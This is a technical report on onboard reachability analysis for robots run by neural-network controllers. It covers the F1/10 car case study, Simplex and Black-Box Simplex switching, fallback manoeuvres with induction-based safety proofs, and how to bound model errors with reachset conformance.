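# Real-time onboard reachability for learned controllers on embedded robots

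## What an onboard reachability check does

Reachability analysis computes every state that a moving system can get into, given where it starts and how much its inputs and surroundings may vary. Engineers use it to show that a machine cannot reach a dangerous state, such as a collision. An onboard reachability check runs this computation on the robot itself, many times a second, while a controller that nobody has proved safe controls the robot. If any state the robot could reach in the next moments is unsafe, the check overrides that controller.

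The controllers in this report are neural networks, which engineers train on recorded driving or by trial and error in simulation instead of writing the rules by hand. These networks handle camera images and laser scans well, but they are hard to analyse. A network that steers from images can have more than a million adjustable numbers, and an engineer learns almost nothing about what the robot will do by inspecting them one by one.

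### One control period

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, for example, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) used learned controllers to steer an F1/10, an open-source research car at one-tenth scale, while a separate routine held its speed constant. The car has a laser scanner, cameras and an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a compact embedded computer. One of the networks takes nine distance readings from the laser scanner and returns a steering angle. The car receives 20 commands a second, so the control period, the time between successive commands, is 50 milliseconds. At one metre per second, the car travels five centimetres in that time.

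Each period begins with a measurement of the state, the numbers that, together with the car's inputs, determine how it will move next. Musau and colleagues use four: two position coordinates, speed and heading. Because no sensor is exact, the check can start from a small range around each number, which gives a box of possible states. The network then turns its own sensor readings into a steering command. The check uses that command without analyzing how the network produced it.

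The check then predicts the car's motion using a model of the plant (the physical robot and its equations of motion, as distinct from the controller that drives it). It computes all the positions, speeds and headings the car could have at any moment in the next second if it held the new command. It compares these with the track walls and with the traffic cones on the track, whose positions the software knows beforehand. If nothing overlaps, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise, a simpler controller built for avoiding obstacles steers instead. The procedure repeats every 50 milliseconds with a new measurement.

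The check assumes that the car holds the current command, although the network will issue another one in the next period. A car in a bend may well hit the wall if it keeps one steering angle for a full second, even though the network would have corrected the angle long before then. Musau and colleagues call the assumption quite conservative for this reason. However, it keeps the check simple, because the check has to predict only the car's motion and not the network's future outputs.

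### The reachable set and its approximation

The plant moves according to a differential equation, $\dot{x} = f(x, u, d)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ the command and $d$ the disturbance, a bounded stand-in for whatever the equations leave out, such as drag or friction. The reachable set over the next $T$ seconds is then

$$R_{[0,T]} = \{\, \psi(x_0, u, d, t) \;:\; x_0 \in \chi_0,\; u \in U,\; d \in D,\; t \in [0,T] \,\}.$$

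Here $\psi(x_0, u, d, t)$ is the state at time $t$ on the path that starts from $x_0$ under the command $u$ and the disturbance $d$. The sets $\chi_0$, $U$ and $D$ contain the possible starting states, commands and disturbances. If the car holds its command exactly, $U$ contains only that command. $R$ contains every state on every path, from every start and under every disturbance. The formula comes from *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the longer journal version of the same work. The formula uses a single value of $d$ for each path, but the method also covers a disturbance that changes within $D$ over time, as real friction does.

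The car counts as safe for the next $T$ seconds if $R_{[0,T]} \cap \Lambda = \emptyset$, where $\Lambda$ is the set of unsafe states. For a car alone on a track, $\Lambda$ consists of the walls and the cones. When other cars are present, Musau and colleagues add each one's reachable set to $\Lambda$, assuming that the other car keeps its speed and direction for that short time. If another car brakes or swerves, the check no longer guarantees safety.

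For general nonlinear equations, including a car's, nobody can compute $R$ exactly. The workaround is to compute an over-approximation, a set $\hat{R}$ that certainly contains $R$ and is usually larger. The review *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* covers one large family of methods for this, which start from the set of initial states and push it forward through the equations step by step. Musau and colleagues use boxes, which are crude but need little computation.

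The containment makes the check sound, meaning that it never returns "safe" when the model allows an unsafe state. If $\hat{R}$ misses every obstacle, then $R$, which lies inside it, misses them too. But $\hat{R}$ can overlap an obstacle that $R$ misses. Suppose the car will pass a cone with three centimetres to spare, but $\hat{R}$ extends five centimetres too far on that side. The check returns "unsafe" and the network loses control of the car unnecessarily. This is a false alarm, an "unsafe" answer caused only by the over-approximation. A check that always returned "unsafe" would also be sound, but the network would never drive, so most of the engineering effort goes into making $\hat{R}$ tighter without losing the containment.

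The check is also sound only relative to its model. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, claim safety only with respect to the uncertainties and behaviours they modelled. The guarantee no longer holds if, for example, a patch of ice causes a disturbance outside the range $D$.

The check has to finish between two commands. The reachtime, $T$ in the formula, is how many seconds of the robot's future motion the set covers. The runtime budget is the processor time allowed for one check. For the small car, Musau and colleagues set the reachtime to one second and the budget to 25 milliseconds, half the control period, so the check must run at least forty times faster than real time. It can't report success after covering only part of the reachtime, because a set that covers the first 0.6 seconds gives no guarantee about the remaining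 0.4. Their program therefore computes a coarse set for the whole second first and refines it while time remains. This makes it an anytime algorithm, one that produces a valid answer early and then improves it.

### Why one simulated path is not enough

Simulating the car once from its measured state can miss a collision, because the real car starts from a slightly different state and is pushed by forces that the simulation leaves out. Althoff and Dolan (2011) make this point about planned paths in *Set-Based Computation of Vehicle Behaviors for the Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*. A path can be free of collisions if the vehicle follows it perfectly, while a small deviation that the vehicle's controller permits leads to a collision. A single simulation does take much less computation than a reachability check, and planners for slow robots need little more than that.

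Simulating only the extreme cases can miss a collision, and running more simulations helps less than one might expect. For example, a car might be about to travel one metre towards a wall 99 centimetres away, with a heading that is uncertain by ten degrees to either side of straight ahead. At either extreme, the car advances 98.5 centimetres towards the wall (one metre times the cosine of ten degrees) and stops short, but if it goes straight ahead, it hits the wall. Random sampling would probably find this collision, but Musau and colleagues cite an estimate that each further decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many runs.

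Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, explains that one unsafe simulated trajectory is enough to disprove safety, but proving it requires accounting for every possible trajectory, and a continuous system has infinitely many. An over-approximated set accounts for all of them at once, but it also includes some that cannot happen.

### Forward sets and backward tubes

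The check on the small car works forwards, from the robot's present state to the places it may go. One can also start from the unsafe states and work backwards, to find the states from which the robot can no longer be saved. The result is the backward reachable tube: the states from which the worst disturbance can force the robot into an unsafe state within the horizon, whatever the robot does. The definition is still the current one in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026). In symbols,

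$$\mathcal{B} = \{\, x \;:\; \exists \gamma \;\; \forall u(\cdot) \;\; \exists s \in [0,T] \;\text{ with }\; \psi(x, u, \gamma[u], s) \in \Lambda \,\}.$$

The term $\gamma$ is a rule by which the disturbance responds to the control. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the problem as a game in which the control is chosen to keep the system out of $\Lambda$ and the disturbance is chosen to drive it in. The disturbance can respond to the control at every instant, but not to its future values. Wind doesn't actually react to the robot, but giving the disturbance this advantage ensures that the tube covers the worst disturbance that could occur.

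The word "tube" marks the difference between reaching $\Lambda$ at some time within the horizon and being in it exactly at the end. The distinction is not pedantic, because the equations of motion contain no walls. A simulated car can drive into an obstacle after half a second and be out on the far side after one, and a check of the final instant alone would pass it. (Authors who keep to this vocabulary would also call $R_{[0,T]}$ a tube, since it collects states over an interval.)

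A simplified version of an example from Mitchell shows how forward and backward reachability differ. A point moves right at one unit per second and can also move up or down at up to one unit per second. Three units ahead is a block that extends two units above and two units below the point's current height. The point can climb three units before reaching the block, so it can avoid a collision. If the block extends four units each way, the point cannot avoid it. More generally, a point in front of the block cannot avoid it when its horizontal distance from the block plus its distance above or below the block's centre line is at most half the block's height, so this part of the backward tube is a triangle. The forward set over all possible steering is a widening fan that touches the block in both cases, so it shows that a collision is possible but not whether it can be avoided. Mitchell proves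 more generally that forward sets can establish that a system is safe under every input, but only the backward tube can always determine whether some input keeps it safe.

The example also shows a weakness in the small car's check, which holds a single command. If the point heads straight for the taller block and the reachtime is two seconds, the forward set is a narrow strip that ends one unit short of the block. The check returns "safe", which is correct for those two seconds, but the point can no longer avoid the block. A reachtime somewhat over four seconds would have raised the alarm while there was still room to steer clear. Musau and colleagues followed the same logic when they chose one second, based on the time their car took to stop at speeds below 1.5 metres per second. They acknowledge, however, that their car can still enter a state in which a crash is unavoidable.

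The main obstacle to always using the backward tube is the amount of computation it requires. The standard method solves an equation on a grid over the whole state space, and Bansal and colleagues describe how the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A forward set needs only the neighbourhood of one state and one command, so it was easier to fit into a control period.

### The Simplex architecture

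A check is of little use unless the robot has something to do when the check fails. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, in which an untrusted controller runs until switching logic hands control to a trusted one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle behind Simplex, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (the title of Sha's 2001 article), with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting routine that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They run the fast routine, check that its output is in order, and use the slow one if the output is wrong or late. The combined program always sorts correctly, however bad the fast routine is. A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because nobody can easily tell whether it is the right one. Sha argues that it is enough to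 confirm that the command leads to a state the trusted controller can still handle.

This suits a neural network because the safety argument depends not on the network but on the plant model, the switching logic and the trusted fallback controller, all of which engineers can keep simple. Musau and colleagues used the same check, with its logic unchanged, for one network with about 1.6 million parameters and others with fewer than 5,000. The argument still requires a proof of the switching rule and a trustworthy fallback, and Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) include formal verification in their definition of the fallback controller. Musau and colleagues left their fallback unverified because they were studying the switching, so their guarantee covers the reachable sets but not the car as a whole.

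### From design time to the control loop

For a long time, reachability analysis took too much computation to run during operation, so engineers who used it for a Simplex system did the analysis at design time and gave the robot a finished switching rule. Road vehicles were an early problem for this approach because each traffic situation is unique and no list of scenarios drawn up in advance can be complete. Althoff and Dolan therefore verified safety while the vehicle was driving. Heß, Althoff and Sattel agreed that such a list can't be complete, but judged that verification during operation often took too much computation to be feasible, so they computed reachable sets for a family of short manoeuvres instead.

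*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015), a 2014 conference paper that appeared in print the following January, kept part of the Simplex analysis offline and added a reachability computation that runs inside the control loop, so that the untrusted controller could drive more of the time without any loss of safety. A 2016 journal article with the same title describes porting the algorithm to ARM processors and to Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which are very small chips. It presents this as the first real-time reachability computation on embedded hardware for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with abrupt switches. The check on the small racing car extends that algorithm.

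## Choosing what to check and what to fall back on

The check on the small racing car predicts what will happen if the car keeps applying the network's latest command for the whole reachtime. Designers can instead check a planned trajectory together with a fallback manoeuvre that follows it, such as braking to a stop, or one control period of the network's command followed by the trusted controller. The choice determines whether passing the check protects the robot only for the next second or for as long as the model remains valid.

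### Why a held command is not enough

Suppose a car is driving at 5 metres per second towards a wall that spans the whole track, and it can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. It needs $v^2/2a = 25/8 = 3.125$ metres to stop. A check with a reachtime of 0.5 seconds covers only the next 2.5 metres, so it returns "safe" when the wall is 3 metres away. Full braking from there would still hit the wall at 1 metre per second, but the car does not brake, because the check has approved the network's command. With 20 commands a second, the check first fails when the wall is 2.5 metres away, and the car then hits the wall at about 2.2 metres per second even under full braking.

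When the check approved the command, the car was already in an inevitable collision state, which is a state from which every possible sequence of commands leads to a collision sooner or later. Leaving out disturbances, the set of these states is

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \{\, x \;:\; \forall u(\cdot) \;\; \exists t \ge 0 \;\text{ with }\; \psi(x, u, t) \in \Lambda \,\}.$$

The set of inevitable collision states is the backward reachable tube with no disturbance and an unlimited horizon. A robot outside this set can still avoid a collision, though it may have to act immediately. A check therefore has to keep the robot out of inevitable collision states as well as out of collisions. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checking only whether the next state is safe is not enough, because a physical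 system has inertia and it may be too late to correct by the time the next state is unsafe.

A longer reachtime solves the problem on a straight track. The reachable set must cover the stopping distance plus the distance the car travels before the next check. At 5 metres per second, that is 3.375 metres, or 0.675 seconds of travel. But the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. At 10 metres per second the reachtime has to be 1.3 seconds, and on a track with bends, holding one steering angle for 13 metres leads into a wall almost everywhere, so the check raises frequent false alarms. The racing car has fewer of them because it drives slowly.

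### Checking the way out

The same car can instead check one control period of the network's command followed by full braking. It would travel 0.25 metres during the period and 3.125 metres while braking, 3.375 metres in all. If the wall is 3.5 metres away, the check passes, so the program sends the network's command to the motors and stores the braking manoeuvre. One period later the wall is 3.25 metres away and the new check fails, so the car runs the stored manoeuvre and stops 12.5 centimetres short of the wall, as the previous check predicted.

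The network's steering angle now matters for only 50 milliseconds. After that the trusted controller can steer through the bend while it brakes, so bends cause far fewer false alarms. The drawbacks are that the reachable set has to cover 1.3 seconds at 5 metres per second, compared with 0.675 seconds for the held command, and that the program has to model the trusted controller as well as the plant.

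A check can also cover a longer plan. If a planner outputs the car's motion for the next half second at constant speed, the plan and the braking after it take 1.75 seconds and need 5.625 metres of free track. That is a lot of track, although a plan that slows the car needs less. In return, the program has until the end of the current plan to check the next one, whereas the one-period check has at most 50 milliseconds. Mehmood and colleagues mention road-vehicle planners that work this way, planning around the most likely motion of other cars while keeping an emergency manoeuvre ready.

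Longer plans have two further difficulties. First, uncertainty accumulates. In an experiment with simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues found that a small error in the measured velocities made the reachable set widen at every step, because a fixed list of commands does not correct the error. Second, many learned controllers, including those on the racing car, output a single command and no plan. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, require the untrusted controller to supply its intended future commands on request, and they accept its next command only if those commands lead back to a region where the backup controller is known to work. They describe a trade-off in which more work on the backup controller beforehand reduces what the untrusted controller has to demonstrate while the robot is running.

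### The induction that makes safety last

Whether the program checks a plan or a period, the check covers only the time up to the end of the fallback. An induction argument extends the guarantee to all later times if the robot always keeps one stored fallback that has passed the check and accepts new plans only as follows. When a new plan arrives, the program computes the reachable set of that plan followed by the plan's own fallback. If the set avoids $\Lambda$ and ends inside a terminal set, meaning states where the robot can stay safely for good, the robot starts the new plan and stores the new fallback. Otherwise it discards the new plan and runs the stored fallback.

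Mehmood and colleagues prove the result, without assuming anything about the network, for a robot that moves in discrete steps, $x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i, w_i)$, where $w_i$ is the disturbance at step $i$. They call a command sequence permanently safe from a state $x$ if a robot that starts at $x$, applies the commands in order and then repeats the last one forever never violates a constraint, whatever disturbances occur. Suppose the robot holds such a sequence at step $i$. If the program rejects the new proposal, the robot applies the first stored command. The remaining commands are permanently safe from $x_{i+1}$, because the definition already allowed for every disturbance on the way there. If the program accepts the proposal, the check has established that the new sequence is permanently safe. In both cases the robot holds a permanently safe sequence at step $i+1$ and, by induction, at every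 later step.

The robot needs a safe sequence stored before its first step, or it will have nothing to run if the controller's first proposal is rejected. Mehmood and colleagues start their simulated ground robots at rest with zero acceleration stored, and their simulated aircraft with a stored instruction to circle clockwise indefinitely.

The check also has to be sound. A single wrong "safe" replaces a good fallback with a bad one, and the error may not show until the robot needs that fallback. A wrong "unsafe" avoids this problem because the robot keeps its old fallback.

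The disturbances have to stay within their bounds, because the step from $i$ to $i+1$ relies on the real state lying inside the set that the program computed for it. Otherwise the car starts its stored braking manoeuvre from an unchecked state. The next check may find a new safe plan, but one isn't guaranteed to exist.

The terminal set is the premise that designers find hardest to satisfy. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, state the condition for a trusted controller as two requirements on a region $S_r$ of states:

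$$S_r \cap S_{\mathrm{bad}} = \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{reach}_\infty(S_r) \subseteq S_r.$$

The terminal set contains no unsafe state, and a robot that starts inside it under the trusted controller never leaves it. Without the second requirement, a fallback could end with the car still moving at 3 metres per second and a wall just ahead. That would only postpone the problem with the held command. For a car, the obvious terminal set is standing still. Mehmood and colleagues suggest the nearest emergency landing site for a drone. For fast fixed-wing aircraft, they suggest a set of non-intersecting circles, which gives a human time to intervene. None of these choices is safe everywhere. For example, a car that stops on a railway crossing meets the requirements only if the model omits the train.

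That example also shows that the check must have assumed the right unsafe states. If a pedestrian steps into the braking path after the check has passed, the stored fallback is no longer safe. $\Lambda$ therefore has to include every place that other road users might reach before the fallback ends, and afterwards too if the car will stay where it stopped. Similarly, if a new obstacle appears inside a terminal set computed at design time, the proof for that set no longer applies.

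Finally, the check has to finish in time, but this premise is easier to satisfy than it sounds. If the check is late, the program rejects the plan and the robot runs its stored fallback. A robot whose checks always finished late would stay safe but accomplish nothing. Mehmood and colleagues describe this as replacing a safety problem with a performance problem.

### Combining an offline region with an online check

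In the 2014 design by Stanley Bak, Taylor Johnson, Marco Caccamo and Lui Sha, engineers compute the terminal set at design time, and the robot computes the way back to it while running. For a linear plant $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, the engineers use a standard optimisation method, solving linear matrix inequalities (LMIs), to find a trusted controller $u = Kx$ and a matrix $P$ such that $x^{\mathsf T} P x$ keeps falling and the robot respects every limit as long as $x^{\mathsf T} P x < 1$. The states with $x^{\mathsf T} P x < 1$ form an ellipsoid, which is a terminal set because the trusted controller keeps the robot inside it.

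*Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) gives three reasons why the ellipsoid is an unnecessarily small region for the untrusted controller. The method excludes every state in which the trusted controller would push the motor to its limit, although the controller can often still recover from such states. The ellipsoid also fits other shapes badly. In ten dimensions, for example, a ball of radius 1 has a volume of 2.55, while the box around it has a volume of 1,024. Finally, the switching rule has to allow for any command the untrusted controller might send during one period, so designers keep a buffer inside the ellipsoid's edge and switch to the trusted controller before the robot reaches the edge.

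Simulating the trusted controller from every point of a grid would give a better region, but the grid grows too quickly with the number of dimensions. Bak and colleagues calculate that 100 divisions in each of 11 dimensions, at one microsecond per simulation, would take 317 million years. An hour of simulation would allow only about seven divisions per dimension, which for an angle means one every 51 degrees.

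Their own rule allows the untrusted controller to leave the ellipsoid. In each period, the program computes the set of states the robot can reach if it follows the untrusted command and then switches to the trusted controller. If this set violates no limit and returns to the ellipsoid, the untrusted controller keeps control. The program can stop computing once the set has returned, because the offline proof covers everything after that. It also needs no buffer for arbitrary commands, since it knows which command the controller has sent.

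Bak and colleagues tested the rule on a saturated inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller balances by moving its base, with a limit on how hard the motor can push. The abstract of *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* reports a usable region 227% larger than with "the earlier approach". It mentions two earlier approaches, the optimisation method and an offline reachability computation, but the slides suggest which one is meant. Bak and colleagues took the pendulum from the earlier ellipsoid design, divided its four-dimensional state space into a grid and counted the points that fell in each region. They treated simulation from the grid points as the best possible result, and it came out at 247%. The 227% is therefore most naturally a comparison with the ellipsoid that the optimisation method produces. Johnson compares the regions in the same way in the Air Force Research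 Laboratory's *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), where the two alternatives are unverified simulation and ellipsoids from LMIs.

The wording leaves the size of the gain unclear. "227% larger" means 3.27 times the size, but the 2016 journal article, also called *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, describes the region as "over twice as large", which fits 2.27 times better. On either reading, the online check verified between 92% and 94% of the region that simulation found recoverable, so it lost very little to over-approximation for this pendulum. The gain was measured by counting grid points on one system with four state variables. It does not show how much longer an untrusted controller would stay in control, which depends on how often that controller visits the additional states.

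### Black-box Simplex

The combined design still needs a trusted controller with a proven region around it. This is hard to provide for a nonlinear robot, and Maderbacher and colleagues observe that it is simply assumed in many papers on Simplex. Mehmood and colleagues drop the requirement in a variant called the Black-Box Simplex Architecture, in which neither controller has a proof. The untrusted controller sends its command to a second controller, which returns a full sequence that starts with that command. A decision module then checks whether the whole sequence is permanently safe. If it is, the module stores it and the robot applies its first command. If not, the robot continues with the last sequence that passed. This fallback is safe because the module checked that sequence, even if the controller that produced it is often wrong.

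Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the untrusted controller keeps full control if all its commands leave the robot in a state with some permanently safe command sequence, the second controller always finds such a sequence when one exists, and the module accepts every such sequence. Real components meet these conditions only partly, and each shortfall causes unnecessary overrides.

In one simulation, twelve robots started on a circle and each had to cross to the opposite side. The module treated a final state as safe forever if no two robots' straight-line paths would cross. It rejected the untrusted controller's proposal ten times, and all twelve robots reached their targets. The closest approach was 1.724 units, and the permitted minimum was 1.7.

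The other simulation used F-16 models with 16 state variables each and an air-traffic avoidance system that neural networks had compressed from a very large table. The system's designers had mostly analysed it for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, where 500 feet counts as a near collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft safe, but kept them 5,342 feet apart and turned them far off course, while Black-Box Simplex brought them to 1,600 feet. With fifteen aircraft and 240 state variables, Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,500.5 feet apart, and the networks alone did not keep them safe.

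These aircraft results come from simulation, not reachable sets. The experiment assumed an exact model and no disturbances, in which case one simulation is enough. Mehmood and colleagues computed reachable sets only for seven of the simpler robots, in about two milliseconds on a laptop. Speed is also a limitation. Their program simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so a single core simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could cover only about seven seconds of each one's flight in a two-second decision period. An onboard version would probably need faster code or several cores.

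### Returning control to the network

After an override, the designer has to decide when the network may control the robot again. Abate and colleagues never return control to it. They treat a rejected proposal as a fault in the untrusted controller, so the robot runs its stored commands back to the safe region and uses the backup controller from then on. This is reasonable if a rejection is a sign of something broken, but for a neural network that makes an occasional bad choice, it ends the mission at the first false alarm. The twelve robots that crossed the circle despite ten rejections would have failed under this rule.

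Black-Box Simplex returns control to the learned controller as soon as a new proposal passes the check. Mehmood and colleagues call this reverse switching. The induction needs no special rule for it, because the check starts from the robot's present state and covers the entire new fallback. A proposal that passes is therefore safe even if the previous one failed.

Returning control to the network immediately can still produce odd behaviour, as the car braking in front of the wall shows. The car has 12.5 centimetres to spare, so the check passes again once the speed drops below 2.5 metres per second, when the car covers less than that distance in one control period. If the network regains control at 2.4 metres per second and holds that speed, the car uses up 12 of the 12.5 centimetres in a single period. The next check fails, and the car brakes to a halt half a centimetre from the wall. The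 car stays safe but jerks for no benefit. A designer can prevent this by requiring several passed checks in a row, or a wider margin, before the network returns. Waiting does not reduce safety, since the robot can follow a permanently safe fallback for as long as necessary, but it delays the robot's task.

The 2025 design by Maderbacher and colleagues also makes a new decision in every control cycle, but one decision can change later ones. The program checks whether the network's command keeps the robot inside the region where the trusted controller is proven safe. If not, the program tries to extend the region. It takes the states that the command would lead to, enlarges them into a box to cover nearby states too, and computes where the trusted controller would take them, one cycle at a time. If the computed sets return to the known region or to states they have already covered, without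 touching an unsafe state, the program adds them all to the region. The next time, it accepts the same command without a new proof.

If the trusted controller fails from those states, the program searches for a patch, a short series of commands that leads back to the region, and adds it to the controller. Maderbacher and colleagues illustrate this with a single variable $x$ that must stay between −3 and 8, while the untrusted controller tries to keep it as high as possible. The initial region runs from −1 to 2, and one extension raises the upper end to 4. From 6, the trusted controller would let $x$ drift past the limit, so the program finds the patch "down, down", which extends the region to 6. Another patch extends it to 8.

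The black-box design repeats its full check in every period, while this one needs fewer proofs as the robot returns to states the program has already verified. That suits a small processor once the verified region has grown, but the early proofs take the most computation. Maderbacher and colleagues acknowledge that a robot usually lacks the computing power to run them between two commands. In that case the trusted controller takes over temporarily, and the program verifies the new states in the background or after the run. The method also applies only to plants whose equations are linear within each mode of operation, so engineers would have to approximate a real car's steering with linear pieces before using it.

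## Modelling the robot and bounding the model's errors

The check is sound only if its model can reproduce everything the real robot might do. Engineers write equations that a small processor can evaluate quickly, then add enough uncertainty to cover their errors without causing frequent false alarms.

### The kinematic bicycle model

For the small racing car, Musau and colleagues use the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that each rolls exactly where it points:

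$$\beta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{l_r}{L}\tan\delta\right), \qquad \dot{x} = v\cos(\theta+\beta), \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin(\theta+\beta),$$

$$\dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{L}\cos\beta\,\tan\delta, \qquad \dot{v} = c_a c_m (u_v - c_h) - c_a v.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the position of the car's centre of mass, $v$ its speed, $\theta$ its heading, $\delta$ the steering angle and $u_v$ the throttle. The axles are $L$ = 45 centimetres apart, and the centre of mass is $l_r$ = 22.5 centimetres in front of the rear axle. The constants $c_a$, $c_m$ and $c_h$ describe the motor. At a fixed throttle, the speed approaches $c_m(u_v - c_h)$, and most of the change happens in about $1/c_a$ seconds, which is a third of a second on the real car.

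The angle $\beta$ is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre of mass moves. Musau and colleagues set it to zero, reasoning that it is small at low speeds. But in the formula $\beta$ depends on the steering angle, not the speed, and it is about 10 degrees when the steering angle is 20 degrees. The simplified equations are exact for the middle of the rear axle. If the software tracks the centre of mass instead, the predicted position at that steering angle is off by about 17 centimetres after one metre of travel, and the disturbance bounds have to cover this error.

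The model typically tracks a car well at speeds below about 5 metres per second. It assumes that the wheels roll in the direction they point, which holds only while the tyres can supply enough sideways force. At 20 degrees of steering, the car turns on a radius of 1.24 metres. This takes a sideways acceleration of 1.8 metres per second squared at 1.5 metres per second, the top speed in these tests. At 5 metres per second it would take about 20 metres per second squared, roughly twice the acceleration of gravity, so the real car would slide wide of the arc the model predicts. Faster cars need a model that includes tyre forces.

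### From an equation to a differential inclusion

A differential equation gives one rate of change for each state. Once the constants and disturbances are intervals, each state has a whole set of possible rates, and the equation becomes a differential inclusion:

$$\dot{\mathbf{x}} \in F(\mathbf{x}) = \{\, f(\mathbf{x}, u, d, p) \;:\; d \in D,\; p \in P \,\}.$$

The bold $\mathbf{x}$ is the full state, and $P$ contains the possible values of the constants. Any path whose rate of change stays inside $F$ is a solution, so the inclusion covers both a motor constant with an uncertain value and one that drifts as the battery drains. Musau and colleagues put intervals on $c_a$, $c_m$ and $c_h$ and add separate disturbances to $\dot{v}$ and $\dot{\theta}$.

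Small intervals can matter a lot over a long reachtime. If the heading rate is uncertain by 0.05 radians per second, a car moving at 1 metre per second can be 2.5 centimetres off to the side after one second and 10 centimetres off after two.

The bounds also depend on how the program evaluates the intervals. Suppose $c_a$ lies between 2.7 and 3.3 and the car has settled at 1 metre per second, so its true acceleration is zero. A program that evaluates the two terms of $\dot{v}$ separately gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6 metres per second squared, because it treats $c_a$ as if it could differ between the terms. Rewriting the equation as $c_a(c_m(u_v - c_h) - v)$ removes this error.

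### Why a good fit is not a bound

Musau and colleagues fitted the three constants to recorded drives and reported a mean squared error of 0.000675 for the real car. A reachability check needs the largest error, which this average does not give. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that a model fitted this way describes the system well on average, but the fit does not bound how far the model can deviate from the system. If the figure is in square metres of position error, for example, it is consistent with a model that is exactly right 99% of the time and wrong by 26 centimetres the rest of the time.

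The average also depends on the conditions during recording. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, ran a car brake on a test bench eight times, with hot, cold, wet and corroded discs. One model fitted to six of the tests together had a mean squared error in pressure roughly eight to sixteen times that of models fitted to each test alone. Similarly, constants fitted on a dry floor can be wrong on a damp one.

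### Testing the bounds against recorded runs

The appropriate test is reachset conformance. The definition in *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) starts from a series of recorded runs. Run $m$ has a starting state, a sequence of inputs and measured outputs $y_m(t)$. Engineers compute the model's reachable set $\mathcal{R}^{(m)}(t)$ from the same start and inputs, and the model passes if

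$$y_m(t) \in \mathcal{R}^{(m)}(t) \quad \text{for every run } m \text{ and every } t \in [0, t^*].$$

The duration $t^*$ should be at least the reachtime, since a model that passes a half-second test may fail a one-second test. The runs also have to include the motions that the check predicts. If the check predicts one control period followed by full braking, engineers have to record full braking, which is rare in ordinary driving.

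Engineers fit a nominal model, decide where uncertainty enters it, and then calibrate the size of each uncertainty. A simple way to start the calibration, used in *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), is to predict each recorded state from the one before it, subtract the prediction from the measurement, and place the centre of the disturbance set at the centre of the smallest box that contains all the differences. The widths must then be large enough for the sets computed over many steps to contain the recorded runs. Very wide intervals would pass this test trivially, so the procedure looks for the smallest sets that pass.

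Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff turn the search for the widths into a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Leaving out uncertainty about the starting state, they require that each deviation from the nominal prediction $\bar{y}_k$ satisfy

$$y_k - \bar{y}_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k} B_{k,i}\, G\, b_i, \qquad |b_i| \le \alpha.$$

The columns of $G$ are the directions in which disturbances can act, $b_i$ is the disturbance at step $i$, and $B_{k,i}$ gives its effect at step $k$ in the model linearised around the nominal path. A separate term covers the linearisation error. The program finds the smallest sizes $\alpha$, weighted by how much each one enlarges the reachable sets, for which some sequence of disturbances accounts for every measurement. Both the disturbances and the sizes appear linearly, even if the robot's equations are nonlinear.

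Reachset conformance allows a different sequence of disturbances to explain each moment of a run. Trace conformance is stricter and requires a single sequence to explain the whole run. Simulation conformance is the strictest, because the model must reproduce the measured states step by step as well as the outputs. On a simulated planar quadrotor, simulation conformance made the sets about 1.7 times as large per output dimension. Reachset conformance is enough for collision checking, which only tests whether a set touches an obstacle.

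### What the recorded runs prove

Passing the test shows only that the model encloses the runs in the data. In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), full conformance means enclosing every behaviour in every possible test case, which a finite number of samples can check but never prove. What remains is a statistical guarantee about the next run. If the procedure chooses $d$ sizes from $n$ independent runs, the expected probability that the model encloses a new one is at least

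$$1 - \frac{d}{n+1}.$$

Lützow and colleagues also derive a stronger guarantee that is not an average over data sets. For a pendulum with five sizes to choose, 500 runs are enough to establish with near certainty that the model encloses at least 95% of new runs, and about 1,160 are needed for 98%. On measured data from an industrial robot arm, a model calibrated on 200 short windows enclosed about 98% of unseen windows, compared with a guaranteed average of 97%.

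These percentages are low for a safety argument. A car that checks 20 times a second makes 1,200 predictions a minute, so a 5% failure rate would mean 60 failed predictions a minute. A robot that leaves its computed set crashes only if an obstacle is also near the edge of the set, but the proof no longer covers it. To guarantee an average of 999,999 enclosed runs in a million with five sizes, the formula requires about five million independent runs.

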